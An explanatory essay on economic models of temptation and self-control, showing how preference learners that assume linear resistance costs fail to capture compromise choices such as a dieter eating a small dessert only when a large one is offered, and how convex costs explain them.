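# How assuming linear self-control costs makes preference learners misread compromise choices

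## Temptation, self-control and learning values from choices

People who face a temptation often compromise between resisting it and giving in fully. Noor and Takeoka (2010), in *Uphill self-control*, give the example of a dieter who skips dessert when only a small one is on offer. When a large dessert is also on offer, the dieter finds it harder to have nothing and eats the small one as a compromise. The large dessert changes the dieter's choice even though the dieter never eats it. Borah and Garg (2021) describe the same pattern in a customer who buys no cola when the outlet sells only a 300 ml serving but orders that serving when a 750 ml one is also available.

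Noor and Takeoka suggest that self-control may be uphill, with each further step away from temptation taking more effort than the last. This matters for a preference learner, an algorithm that infers a person's values from observed choices. If the learner has data only from the evening with the large dessert, it will probably infer that the dieter likes small desserts. The data from both evenings conflict, so what the learner infers from them depends on the account of self-control its designers built in. If that account cannot produce the reversal, the learner will still return an estimate of the dieter's values. What will that estimate be, and in which direction will it err?

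### Two utilities and a cost

The usual starting point is a model in *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001), in which a person chooses twice. In the morning she chooses a menu, meaning the set of options she will have at lunchtime, for instance by picking a restaurant. At lunchtime she chooses a dish from that menu.

Every option carries two numbers. Its commitment utility, u, measures how good the option is by the person's own judgement ahead of time. It shows in the choices she makes when nothing tempts her. (Noor and Takeoka call it normative utility.) Its temptation utility, v, measures how strongly the option appeals to her at the moment of choice. For the dieter, suppose the numbers are these:

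| Option | Commitment utility (u) | Temptation utility (v) |
|---|---|---|
| No dessert | 4 | 0 |
| Small dessert | 2 | 1 |
| Large dessert | −1 | 2 |

The figures are invented for illustration. The two rankings run in opposite directions, with the small dessert in the middle of both. Noor and Takeoka prove that a person's preferences over menus determine u and v only up to a choice of unit and of each scale's zero point, so the minus sign has no special meaning. The important differences are in commitment utility, where the large dessert lies three units below the small one and the small one lies two units below having nothing.

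How hard it is to resist temptation depends on what the person passes up. The temptation gap is the highest temptation utility on the menu minus that of the option she takes. With all three desserts on the menu, the gap is 2 if she skips dessert, 1 if she takes the small one, and 0 if she takes the large one. Without the large dessert, the gap falls to 1 for skipping and 0 for the small one. Apart from the option she takes, only the most tempting option on the menu matters. Gul and Pesendorfer assume this deliberately, and they mention that one could imagine temptation adding up instead, so that longer menus are harder to face.

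The self-control cost, φ, turns the gap into a loss of utility. It is zero when the gap is zero and grows with the gap. The value of a menu, W, is then

W = u(option chosen) − φ(temptation gap of that option),

and the person picks whichever option makes this difference largest. Gul and Pesendorfer take φ to be linear, so that each extra unit of gap costs the same. Noor and Takeoka let it be convex, so that each extra unit costs more.

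It is debatable whether u alone, or some blend of u and v, should count as what the person values. An older tradition, which began with Robert Strotz in 1955, treats the morning self and the lunchtime self as two people with different tastes. On that view, removing an option is never a clear improvement, because one of the two may lose by it. Gul and Pesendorfer's person has one set of preferences throughout, and she is better off without a temptation she would rather avoid. This is a good but not conclusive reason for a preference learner to target u. Someone who thinks the lunchtime appetite deserves some weight would still want an algorithm to distinguish u from v before weighing them.

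### Choosing a menu and choosing from it

A person's choice of restaurant in the morning reveals different information from her choice of dish at lunch. In Gul and Pesendorfer's example, the dishes are a vegetarian dish and a hamburger. If in the morning she prefers a restaurant with only the vegetarian dish to one with only the hamburger, this shows her commitment ranking, because neither restaurant gives her anything to resist. If she also prefers the vegetarian-only restaurant to one that serves both, the hamburger must tempt her, because an extra dish that she could ignore would do no harm. And if she prefers the restaurant with both dishes to the one with only the hamburger, she presumably expects to resist the hamburger; otherwise she would eat it at either restaurant. Noor and Takeoka use such rankings to measure the self-control cost, which is the commitment utility of the vegetarian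 dish minus the value of the menu that contains both.

Lunchtime choices reveal much less, because a person who orders the vegetarian dish may have struggled or may simply not care for hamburgers. In *Temptation*, Lipman and Pesendorfer (2011) describe someone who is trying to eat fewer calories but behaves at the table exactly like a lover of rich food. The two differ only in their choice of restaurant, because the person cutting calories avoids rich menus.

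Morning choices can also mislead a learner. Lipman and Pesendorfer report an experiment in which Marco Casari offered people $100 soon or $110 later. About 65% took the early money when it was close but preferred to wait when both dates were further away. Casari then let these people bind themselves in advance to the later payment, and 61.5% accepted when binding was free, but only 17.9% did when it cost $2. These figures suggest that a learner should not treat a refusal to pay for commitment as proof that nothing tempts the person. They don't show how many tempted people such a test misses, because this kind of reversal can have causes other than temptation.

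People can also misjudge themselves. Someone may value having the vegetarian dish on the menu and then order the hamburger every time, which Lipman and Pesendorfer interpret as self-deception. Her morning ranking of menus then shows what she expected to eat, while the lunchtime record shows what she ate. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozdenoren, in *Willpower and compromise effect*, therefore build their theory of limited willpower on both kinds of data, whereas Noor and Takeoka start from preferences over menus and derive the later choices from them. A preference learner working from purchase records or clicks usually has plenty of data on those later choices but hardly any on how people rank menus.

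### The Weak Axiom and the compromise effect

The Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference (WARP) is economists' standard test for whether a set of choices could come from one fixed ranking of the options. The literature on it goes back to Paul Samuelson's 1938 work on consumer theory (Bossert and Suzumura 2007). As Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Preferences*, WARP requires that someone who chooses X when Y is available never chooses Y without also choosing X from a menu that contains both. For a person who always picks exactly one option, WARP holds exactly when removing an option she did not choose never changes her choice.

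The dieter fails the test. The dieter picks the small dessert from the full menu, but removing the large dessert, which the dieter was not going to eat, changes the choice to no dessert.

Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, explain that a person's choices across all possible menus fit the maximisation of a single preference ranking if and only if they satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP). When the axiom fails, an observer can no longer infer that a person prefers the option she chose to everything else that was available. The order in which options are offered also begins to matter. Suppose a waiter first offers the large dessert, takes it away when the dieter declines, and only then offers the small one. If the dieter treats the second offer as a new menu, the choice is no dessert, although all three options were available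 during the evening. Schenone (2023) points out that a WARP failure does not show whether the ranking that the choices reveal is incomplete or inconsistent, or is a proper ranking that fails to account for the choices.

Consumer researchers studied middle options well before economists connected them with self-control. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, predicted that a product would gain market share when it became the middle option in a set, and called this the compromise effect. The main study asked 372 marketing students to choose among calculators, televisions, apartments, mouthwashes and calculator batteries, each described by two attributes that had to be traded off, such as price and picture quality. On average, a product's share was 17.5 percentage points larger when it was the compromise, and the difference was statistically significant in nine of eleven cases. A $299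 television, for example, took 23% of choices when it was not the middle option and 48% when it was. Simonson argued that people who are unsure how much each attribute matters pick the option that is easiest to justify. The study is limited as evidence about the dieter because each student saw only one version of each product set, so the results describe shares in a group rather than one person changing course, and because few people have to resist products like calculators. Below, "compromise choice" refers more narrowly to choosing an option that is intermediate in both commitment and temptation utility because a more tempting one is present. People also pick middle options for other reasons, so a middle choice in real data may not be of this kind.

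### How a preference learner works

Economists infer people's values from their behaviour by estimating models of discrete choice. Computer scientists do something very similar called inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000. It infers a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high score. The largest published application known to Rawat and Rust (2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*) comes from Google Maps. Its developers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

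In every case, the designer writes down a model that takes a person's values and a menu as inputs and gives the probability of each choice. The algorithm then tries out candidate values and favours those that make the observed choices likely. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) uses the Bayesian version, in which each candidate begins with a prior probability and the algorithm multiplies this by the probability of the observed choices under that candidate. Rawat and Rust stress that many different reward functions can account for the same behaviour, so the inferred values depend in good part on the model's assumptions.

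One of those assumptions concerns noise. Real people do not choose the same thing every time, and a model that predicted perfect consistency would assign probability zero to most real records. The common remedy is the softmax rule, which economists know as the logit model. If U(a) is the utility that the model gives to option a, then

P(a) = exp(αU(a)) / Σ exp(αU(b)),

where the sum runs over every option b on the menu. The parameter α sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At α = 0 the choice is random, and as α grows the person comes close to always taking the best. With two options whose utilities differ by one unit, the better one has a probability of about 73% when α is 1 and about 95% when α is 3.

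People's choices can look random even when they choose carefully. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) presents the usual economic interpretation, in which each option's utility includes a component that the person knows but the analyst does not. The person chooses optimally given that component, and the choice looks random only to the analyst.

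Developers of language models use the same rule. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to a prompt, and the algorithm fits a reward function under which the preferred answers tend to score higher. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula for these comparisons from the logit model of choice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that such data determine only relative rewards, because the choice probabilities depend only on differences in reward. Each comparison is a menu of two, so it has no middle option. Zeng and colleagues also note a limitation when the analyst learns from demonstrations and sees only what the person chose, which is that the model assumes complete information about the menu. This requirement is demanding in the dieter's case, because a record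 of small desserts eaten would also have to include the large desserts left alone.

Temptation affects choices systematically, unlike softmax noise. Evans and colleagues give the example of a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict this person's behaviour very well and still get their values wrong. In one of their worked examples, an agent eats twice at a doughnut shop and once at a vegetarian café. Their algorithm, which allows for hyperbolic discounting (a tendency to overweight rewards that are available soon), assigns a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café. This is weak support, as expected from three meals. An algorithm that does not model hyperbolic discounting infers a preference for doughnuts and has to treat the café visit as noise.

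In the dieter's case, unlike this one, the menu changes. Under the softmax rule, the odds between two options depend only on the difference between their utilities. If every option keeps the same utility on every menu, adding a large dessert lowers the probabilities of the other two options in equal proportion, so the odds between no dessert and the small dessert stay the same. But the dieter's odds reverse when the large dessert is added. For a model to reproduce this, the difference in utility between no dessert and the small dessert must change, and in a model of self-control only the term φ could change it.

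## What a learner assumes when resistance costs are linear

Gul and Pesendorfer start from a person's morning ranking of menus rather than from a cost function. They impose four axioms on the ranking and prove that it satisfies all four exactly when a certain formula with linear costs describes it. A learner that uses this formula therefore also assumes the axioms, whether or not its designers considered them.

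### The formula and its four axioms

Gul and Pesendorfer give a menu A the value

W(A) = max [u(a) + v(a)] − max v(b),

where a and b each range over all the options on the menu. The first maximum belongs to the option the person will take, and the second to the most tempting one, which may be different. If she takes a, the menu is worth u(a) minus the temptation gap, so each unit of gap costs her one unit of utility. The formula has no separate κ because it measures v in units of cost. The dessert example has a temptation scale of its own, running from 0 to 2, and there κ is the exchange rate between the two scales:

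W(A) = max [u(a) + κv(a)] − κ max v(b).

Two of the axioms are familiar from ordinary utility theory. The person can compare any two menus without her comparisons running in a circle, and a very small change to a menu never makes its value jump. The second axiom, Strong Continuity, excludes anyone who cannot resist temptation at all. Such a person eats whichever dish is even slightly more tempting, so a tiny increase in the hamburger's appeal can switch her from the vegetarian dish to the hamburger and make the menu's value drop abruptly. Gul and Pesendorfer include her by using a weaker continuity axiom. She is the limiting case in which κ grows without bound.

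The next axiom, Set Betweenness, is specific to temptation. If menu A is at least as good as menu B, then the menu that combines them ranks between the two. The restaurant with both dishes is no better than the vegetarian one and no worse than the hamburger place. Lipman and Pesendorfer describe a dieter who prefers broccoli alone to broccoli and chocolate, prefers that pair to broccoli and potato chips, and likes a menu with all three least. This ranking seems natural, perhaps because the dieter does not know which snack will appeal that evening, so a second snack adds another chance of giving in. Set Betweenness rules it out because the menu with all three combines the two pairs and so cannot rank below both.

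Set Betweenness does not make costs linear. Gul and Pesendorfer derive it from the ideas that an option the person does not choose can only harm her, and that only the most tempting such option does so. Both remain true if the cost of the temptation gap is convex.

The linearity comes from the remaining axiom, Independence. It concerns lotteries, so the theory treats every option as a lottery, and a dessert she is sure to get is a lottery with one outcome. If a person prefers menu A to menu B, Independence requires that she also prefer a mixture of A and a third menu C to a mixture of B and C in the same proportion. The mixture of A and C contains one lottery for every pairing of an option from A with an option from C. Gul and Pesendorfer justify the axiom in two steps. First, if a coin toss before lunch decides whether she gets A or C, the chance of getting C should not affect how she ranks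 A against B. Second, she should not mind whether the coin is tossed before or after she chooses her dish.

Lipman and Pesendorfer doubt the second step, and the dessert example shows why it matters. Take κ = 1, and suppose a coin toss decides whether the small dessert is available. If the toss comes before the dieter chooses, the menu is equally likely to be no dessert or the small one, worth 4 − 1 = 3, and no dessert only, worth 4, so the average is 3.5. If the dieter chooses first, the options are no dessert and a coin toss for the small one. The toss has a temptation utility of 0.5, so turning it down costs 0.5, and this menu is also worth 4 − 0.5 = 3.5.

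The two figures agree only because a half chance of a temptation costs exactly half as much to resist as a certain one. Lipman and Pesendorfer find it plausible that uncertainty weakens a temptation, in which case the dieter would rather choose before the coin lands. That preference violates Independence and corresponds to convex costs. They add that Noor and Takeoka's version of the theory, in which resistance becomes more costly as the menu becomes more tempting, keeps all of Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms except Independence. Assuming linear costs therefore means assuming that people don't care whether they choose before or after a coin toss, and a designer of recommender systems is unlikely to have a view on that.

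### Why the most tempting option drops out of the choice

At lunchtime the menu is fixed. Write M for the highest temptation utility on it. If the person takes option a, she gets

u(a) − κ(M − v(a)) = u(a) + κv(a) − κM.

The last term is the same whichever option she takes. When she compares a with another option b, the two copies of κM cancel, and a wins if

u(a) + κv(a) > u(b) + κv(b).

In this inequality, each option's choice score, u + κv, does not depend on the rest of the menu. The person takes the option with the highest score. Removing an option she would not have taken leaves her original choice with the highest score, so she still takes it and WARP holds.

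For the three desserts, the scores are 4 for no dessert, 2 + κ for the small one and −1 + 2κ for the large one. No dessert beats the small one when κ is below 2, and the small one beats the large one when κ is below 3. From the full menu the dieter therefore has no dessert if κ is below 2, the small dessert if κ is between 2 and 3, and the large dessert if κ is above 3. One value from each range shows what happens when the large dessert disappears:

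| κ | Scores (none, small, large) | Choice from all three | Value of that menu | Choice without the large dessert | Value of that menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 3, 1 | None | 2 | None | 3 |
| 2.5 | 4, 4.5, 4 | Small | −0.5 | Small | 2 |
| 4 | 4, 6, 7 | Large | −1 | Small | 2 |

In the last row the choice changes, but only because the dieter was eating the large dessert, which isn't on the shorter menu. The dieter never switches from the small dessert on the full menu to no dessert on the shorter one in any row. That switch would require a κ of at least 2 on one evening and at most 2 on the other. At exactly 2, the dieter is indifferent between the small dessert and none on both evenings, so any switch comes only from breaking the tie differently.

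The linear formula can thus produce a middle choice, though only a stable one, and only if the middle option is good enough. If the small dessert's commitment utility falls from 2 to 1 and the other figures stay the same, it beats none only when κ is above 3 and beats the large one only when κ is below 2, so it is never chosen. Its commitment utility must exceed 1.5, the midpoint between those of the other two options. A learner that assumes linear costs and sees someone eat the small dessert must therefore infer that its commitment utility is above 1.5.

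Adding softmax noise does not help. The odds between two options then depend on the difference between their utilities, and κM cancels out of that difference too, so adding the large dessert does not change the odds between the other two.

The four axioms cover only the morning ranking of menus. To show that lunchtime choices maximise u + v, Gul and Pesendorfer add assumptions about how a person ranks pairs of a menu and the option she takes from it. The main ones are that removing an unchosen option never makes her worse off, that no two options each tempt her away from the other, and that a new option can hurt only if it tempts her away from everything already there. They point out that these assumptions would still allow her ranking of dishes to vary with the menu. The assumptions yield a fixed score only when combined with Independence.

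Their counterexample gives each option its own susceptibility to temptation, which is its resistance cost per unit of gap. Suppose this cost is 1.8 for no dessert and 1 for the small dessert. From the full menu, no dessert yields 4 − 3.6 = 0.4 and the small one yields 2 − 1 = 1, so the dieter eats the small one. Without the large dessert, no dessert yields 2.2 and the small one yields 2, so the dieter skips dessert. Each option's cost is still linear in the gap, but the choice reverses because the slopes differ and κM no longer cancels. The fixed score therefore requires the cost per unit to be the same for every option and every size of gap.

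### Paying to remove a temptation one would resist

The term κM affects the value of the menu but not the choice made from it. With κ = 1, the dieter skips dessert on both evenings, yet the evening with the large dessert is worth 2 and the evening without it is worth 3. In the morning, this dieter would give up as much as one unit of commitment utility to have the large dessert taken off the menu, despite never eating it. With κ = 2.5, the dieter eats the small dessert either way, and removing the large one raises the menu's value by 2.5.

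Gul and Pesendorfer prove that a person exercises self-control at a menu exactly when she strictly prefers some smaller menu from which she would make the same choice. An ordinary utility maximiser never has such a preference. Neither does someone who always gives in to temptation, because she values removing a temptation only if doing so changes what she chooses.

A learner can infer at most the sum u + κv from lunchtime choices, and infinitely many pairs of u and v have that sum. With κ = 1, the dieter chooses exactly like someone who feels no temptation and whose commitment utilities are 4, 3 and 1. Gul and Pesendorfer recover v by taking a menu where the person resists a temptation, varying the tempting option she rejects, and measuring how much the menu's value changes.

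Without menu rankings, a learner needs other evidence to distinguish liking from temptation. Of two published learners that assume linear costs, one uses the timing of rewards and the other uses people's ratings.

### Peysakhovich's donut and kale

Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, borrows psychologists' distinction between a fast, automatic system 1 and a slow, deliberate system 2, and gives each its own reward function. The system 2 reward r₂ plays the part of commitment utility and the system 1 reward r₁ that of temptation utility. If a* is the action that system 1 ranks highest, the cognitive control cost of taking action a instead is

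CC(a) = ψ(r₁(a*) − r₁(a)),

and the agent maximises r₂(a) − CC(a). The difference in brackets is the temptation gap. Peysakhovich makes ψ linear "for simplicity", which turns it into a single number that does the work of κ.

In the opening example, a person on a diet chooses between a donut (r₁ = 1, r₂ = −1) and a kale smoothie (r₁ = 0, r₂ = 1). Choosing kale has a self-control cost of ψ and gives system 2 a reward that is higher by 2, so the person chooses kale if ψ is at most 2. If the snack comes a day later, system 1 discounts its reward by γ₁ and system 2 by γ₂. Because γ₁ is smaller than γ₂, the threshold rises to 2γ₂/γ₁. Anyone whose ψ lies between the two thresholds eats a donut today but would commit to kale for tomorrow. Delay reduces the weight on r₁ more than the weight on r₂, so the learner can hope to separate the two rewards by comparing choices made at different delays.

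The experiment extends this to sequences of moves. An agent starts somewhere on a grid, moves one square at a time in any of four directions, and finishes when it reaches the donut or the kale. The parameters are γ₂ = 0.99, γ₁ = 0.6 and ψ = 5. With these values, the agent in the one-off snack choice would take the donut for today (threshold 2) and for tomorrow (3.3), but kale for two days ahead (about 5.4). Similarly, an agent that starts close to the donut on the grid eats it, while one that starts in the corner walks around it to the kale.

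The width of the agent's detour depends on what system 1 expects. Peysakhovich considers a naive version, in which system 1 assumes at each step that the agent will follow system 1's own plan from then on, and a sophisticated version, in which system 1 correctly predicts what the agent will do. Near the donut, the naive agent incurs a self-control cost for passing up a donut it was never going to eat, so it keeps well away. The sophisticated agent passes exactly one square from the donut. Peysakhovich also makes the cancellation explicit in the sophisticated version. The value of system 1's ideal plan is a constant at each state, so we can ignore it when computing what the agent does, but not how well off the agent is.

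For the inference test, Peysakhovich simulated 50 noisy trajectories from every starting square for each kind of agent, then used maximum likelihood to fit three models, each given the true discount factors. The rational model, which has a single reward function, represented both kinds of agent as liking donuts, because only a positive reward could account for agents that eat the donut when they start beside it. A system relying on that model would offer a donut to someone who, by their own judgement, would rather have nothing. The correctly specified two-system models recovered the true preferences, in which donuts appeal to system 1 but are bad for system 2.

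The sophisticated model still recovered the correct order of preferences when fitted to naive agents, but the naive model, when fitted to sophisticated agents, failed in the same way as the rational model. So a learner can have two reward functions, plenty of data and the right discount factors, and still infer the wrong preferences because of one wrong assumption about how self-control works.

That detail was foresight. Peysakhovich gave every simulated agent the linear ψ assumed in the two-system models. In the single snack choice, the shape of ψ could not matter because the only gap is 1, so any function with the same value at 1 would give the same result. On the grid, discounting produces gaps of many sizes, so a convex ψ would probably change the paths. The grid would still be poorly suited to studying compromise choices, because it holds only two items and neither is taken away.

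### A recommender that uses ratings as well as choices

Temptation is a more practical problem for recommender systems, because many of them learn from what users click and watch. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents an early model of the problem and compares a video feed to a bowl of potato chips. If an item appeals to the user's impulsive system 1, the user goes on to the next one. Otherwise, a forward-looking system 2 decides whether to continue. A long session may therefore mean that the content is good or only that it is hard to stop, and a platform cannot tell which from session length. The model has no graded cost of resistance, because the user cannot resist when system 1 is in charge and can resist at no cost when it is not.

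Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, take inspiration from it but model which item a user picks rather than how long the user stays. Each item has an enrichment value u, for what the user really wants from it, and a temptation value v, for its immediate appeal. The user picks the item with the highest choice score,

λu + (1 − λ)v,

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the user's personal weight on enrichment. Dividing by λ does not change the order of the items and gives u + κv with κ = (1 − λ)/λ. A user with λ = 0.25 has a κ of 3, and the range of κ in which the dieter eats the small dessert, from 2 to 3, corresponds to a λ between one quarter and one third. The menu in each round consists of the recommended items and one outside option, such as studying or going to bed.

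This user therefore chooses exactly as Gul and Pesendorfer's linear agent does, but the two models measure welfare differently. Anwar and colleagues aim to maximise the enrichment of what users consume, which a resisted temptation does not reduce. For the dieter with κ = 1, their objective would value both evenings at 4, whereas Gul and Pesendorfer's formula gives 2 and 3. In their discussion, however, they come closer to the formula, describing tempting recommendations as creating desires that are unpleasant to leave unmet.

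Anwar and colleagues use ratings to separate u from v. They assume that a rating is also a mixture of these two values, but with more weight on enrichment, because people reflect more when rating something than when choosing it. If the weights are known, an item's choice score and rating score are enough to solve for both values. For example, if a user's weight on enrichment is 0.25 when choosing and 0.75 when rating, an item with choice score c and rating score r has enrichment (3r − c)/2. An item that scores higher in choice than in rating must be more tempting than enriching. But the platform does not observe the weights either, and different weights would give a different enrichment value for the same scores, so the result depends a good deal on how well the algorithm estimates the weights.

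The algorithm represents each user and each item by two short lists of numbers, one for enrichment and one for temptation. The products of the user's and item's lists give u and v. It uses gradient descent to adjust these lists, the users' weights and the appeal of outside options together, reducing two kinds of error. The first is the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. The second occurs when the algorithm predicts a higher choice score for an option the user passed over than for the one the user took. The platform can see that a user went elsewhere but not where, so the algorithm treats the choice scores of outside options as draws from a normal distribution. It also needs the average enrichment of outside options, which the platform would have to ask about, for instance in short surveys.

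Anwar and colleagues tested the resulting recommender on 1,000 simulated users, 250 items and 100 outside options. The typical user gave enrichment a weight of about 0.25 when choosing and 0.75 when rating. Each user saw 15 random items per round for 25 rounds, then 15 items per round selected by one of five algorithms for another 50 rounds. Four baseline algorithms ranked items by enrichment alone, temptation alone, rating or choice score. The fifth, their own, scored each item by the enrichment a user could expect from a round in which it was recommended, allowing for the chance that the user would prefer the outside option. They prove that this strategy is optimal for users who follow the linear choice rule, if the platform knows everything except which outside option is available.

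It produced the most enrichment in every reported scenario, including those where the platform had to estimate users' values from past data. The baselines relied on a single utility, which caused different problems depending on the platform's items. When those items were more enriching but less tempting than the alternatives, recommending the most enriching items did worse than recommending the most tempting ones, because users ignored the enriching recommendations and chose less enriching alternatives. When the platform's items were more tempting but less enriching, ranking by choice score kept users away from more enriching alternatives.

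A further test used MovieLens, a public collection of 32 million film ratings from about 201,000 users. It doesn't record which films people were shown and passed over, so Anwar and colleagues had to invent that record. They sampled users and films, treated 25 of each user's ratings as 25 rounds of viewing, and filled in the slates that a recommender working from ratings would have shown at the time. A film outside the sample counted as an outside option. They assumed that MovieLens ratings reflect enrichment only. After fitting their model to these data, they treated the estimates as the truth about the users and simulated 50 new rounds. Their algorithm again beat recommendations by rating and by choice score.

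The ratings are real, but the choices in those 50 rounds were made by simulated users who followed the linear rule. The 1,000 users in the main simulation followed the same rule. The results therefore support the claim that two values are better than one for people whose resistance costs are linear, but they provide little evidence about anyone else. Anwar and colleagues did not try a nonlinear cost, and their choice rule has no parameter that could respond to changes in the most tempting item. Slates of 15 would have been a good setting for testing a nonlinear cost, since that item changes from round to round.

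### Cost shapes in other recent models

Other models from 2025 and 2026 also give users two conflicting systems, but most include no self-control cost, linear or otherwise. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025), system 2 decides whether to engage with an item and system 1 decides for how long. A user who wants calm music while working can teach the platform this by refusing distracting songs. If distracting songs hold the user for ten steps on average and calm ones for four, calm music becomes the better recommendation for a platform that maximises engagement only when the user accepts distracting songs less than 40% of the time. A user who refuses a song loses the enjoyment it would have brought, but refusing takes no effort, however tempting the song, so the model has no temptation gap from which to calculate a self-control cost. Shirali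 finds that only users who plan far enough ahead can steer the platform this way, and that a small costly signal, such as an extra click, reduces how far ahead they need to plan.

Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, come closer to the linear formula. Their simulated users act on βG + (1 − β)H, where G is an action's value according to deliberate planning and H its value according to habit. If one reads habit as temptation, this is the choice score of Anwar and colleagues with β in place of λ. Habits grow with repetition, so a user's ranking of actions can shift over the 100,000 steps of a simulation, but making a more tempting action available does not itself shift it. Pairing a module that encourages use with one that discourages long sessions substantially reduced addiction-like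 behaviour in these users, compared with a recommender that only maximised engagement. The modules learn from whether users accept or avoid content and do not estimate G and H separately.

*Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) presents a theory of choice, not a learner. Its system 2 maximises a utility function, while its system 1 chooses at random, with probabilities proportional to each option's attractiveness. Attractiveness and utility may conflict, as v and u do. But system 1's odds between two options depend only on the attractiveness of those two, as in softmax, so adding a large dessert to the menu would not change its odds between the small dessert and none.

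## How convex costs lead people to choose the middle option

In *Uphill self-control*, Noor and Takeoka keep Gul and Pesendorfer's two utilities and their temptation gap, but they let the cost curve upward. A menu A is then worth

W(A) = max [u(a) − φ(max v(b) − v(a))],

where a and b again range over the options on the menu and φ is convex. Setting φ(d) = κd gives back the linear formula. Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, and Takeoka (2007), in *Temptation, Certainty Effect, and Diminishing Self-Control*, had already proposed convex costs independently of each other.

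Suppose the dieter's self-control cost is φ(d) = d², with the same commitment and temptation utilities as before. The cost is then 1 for a gap of 1 and 4 for a gap of 2. For every menu with more than one option, the table shows each option's commitment utility minus the cost of choosing it.

| Menu | None | Small | Large | Choice | Menu value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, small | 4 − 1 = 3 | 2 | | None | 3 |
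| None, large | 4 − 4 = 0 | | −1 | None | 0 |
| Small, large | | 2 − 1 = 1 | −1 | Small | 1 |
| All three | 4 − 4 = 0 | 2 − 1 = 1 | −1 | Small | 1 |

When offered only two options, the dieter chooses no dessert over either the small or the large dessert, and chooses the small dessert over the large one. Someone who saw only these choices would find them consistent and would expect the dieter to skip dessert when all three options are available, but the dieter then eats the small one.

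On every menu, going from the small dessert to none gains two units of commitment utility and gives up one unit of temptation utility. When the small dessert is the most tempting option, that is the first unit of temptation the dieter resists, and resisting it costs 1, so the step is worth taking. When the large dessert is also available, the dieter already resists one unit by choosing the small dessert over the large one. Going from the small dessert to none then means resisting a second unit, which costs 3, more than the step gains.

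Taking the large dessert off the full menu raises the menu's value from 1 to 3. In the linear model, removing an option the person would not have taken helps only by lowering her self-control cost. Here the dieter's self-control cost is 1 on both evenings, so the whole improvement comes from eating better.

The small dessert's effect on a menu's value depends on what else is on the menu. Adding it to a menu with only no dessert lowers the value from 4 to 3, because the dieter now has something to resist. Adding it to a menu with none and large raises the value from 0 to 1, because it gives the dieter an easier way to avoid the large one. Lipman and Pesendorfer describe a dieter who prefers a menu with a healthy dish and a small dessert to one with only the small dessert, but who also likes having the small dessert as a fallback when the menu has the healthy dish and a large dessert. The linear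 model cannot produce both preferences, since the first implies that the healthy dish beats the small dessert and the second implies the opposite. With φ(d) = d², the dieter has both preferences, since the menu with none and small is worth 3, compared with 2 for small alone, and adding small to the menu with none and large raises its value from 0 to 1.

### The condition for a reversal

Call the three options g (good), m (middle) and t (most tempting). Let a be the temptation gap between g and m, and b the gap between m and t. When only g and m are available, g wins if u(g) − φ(a) > u(m), which means

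u(g) − u(m) > φ(a).

When t is there as well, choosing m leaves a gap of b and choosing g leaves a gap of a + b. The middle option beats the good one if u(m) − φ(b) > u(g) − φ(a + b), which means

u(g) − u(m) < φ(a + b) − φ(b).

The choice between g and m therefore reverses when the difference in their commitment utilities lies between φ(a) and φ(a + b) − φ(b). The middle option must also beat the most tempting one, which requires u(m) − u(t) > φ(b).

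The width of this window is φ(a + b) − φ(a) − φ(b). For linear costs, both ends equal κa, so the width is zero and no utilities can produce a reversal. Any strictly convex cost gives a positive width, and for φ(d) = d² the width is 2ab. The dieter has a = b = 1, so the window runs from 1 to 3. Skipping dessert is better than eating the small one by 2, which is in the middle of the window. The small dessert is better than the large one by 3, well above the required 1.

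A stronger temptation widens the window, but it also makes the person more likely to give in altogether. Suppose only the large dessert's temptation utility varies. The dieter skips dessert when it is between 1 and 1.5, takes the small dessert when it is between 1.5 and about 2.7, and takes the large one when it is higher. So a person with convex costs compromises on some menus but not others, and a single menu on which she doesn't compromise is weak evidence that her costs are linear.

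Only additions at the tempting end have this effect. Suppose a restaurant adds a dish that is healthier and less tempting than anything it already serves. The highest temptation utility on the menu stays the same, so the old options keep the same self-control costs and the customer ranks them as before. She either takes the new dish or sticks with her previous choice. Lipman and Pesendorfer make this point about a closely related model. They contrast it with the compromise effect Simonson found in consumer products, which works in both directions. In 2011 they knew of no evidence for or against a one-sided version.

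Concave costs, where each further unit of resistance adds less cost than the last, reverse the pattern. With φ(d) = √d and the same gaps, φ(a) is 1 but φ(a + b) − φ(b) is about 0.41. If skipping dessert were better than eating the small one by 0.7, the dieter would eat the small dessert when it was the only one offered but skip dessert when the large one was offered too.

Jess Benhabib and Alberto Bisin's theory, as Lipman and Pesendorfer describe it, has the same implication. In it, a person gives in completely unless the gain from self-control exceeds some threshold, in which case she exerts complete self-control. Suppose the threshold is 3 and the dieter has his original utilities. Skipping the small dessert gains only 2, so he eats it when it is the only dessert. Skipping the large one gains 5, so he eats nothing when both are available. Adding a large dessert therefore leads to compromise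 if the effort of resisting lies mainly in resisting more, and to abstinence if it lies mainly in starting to resist.

Convexity is one way to make self-control depend on the menu. Noor and Takeoka (2015) consider another in *Menu-dependent self-control*, where a person's self-control weakens in the presence of temptation.

### What replaces Independence

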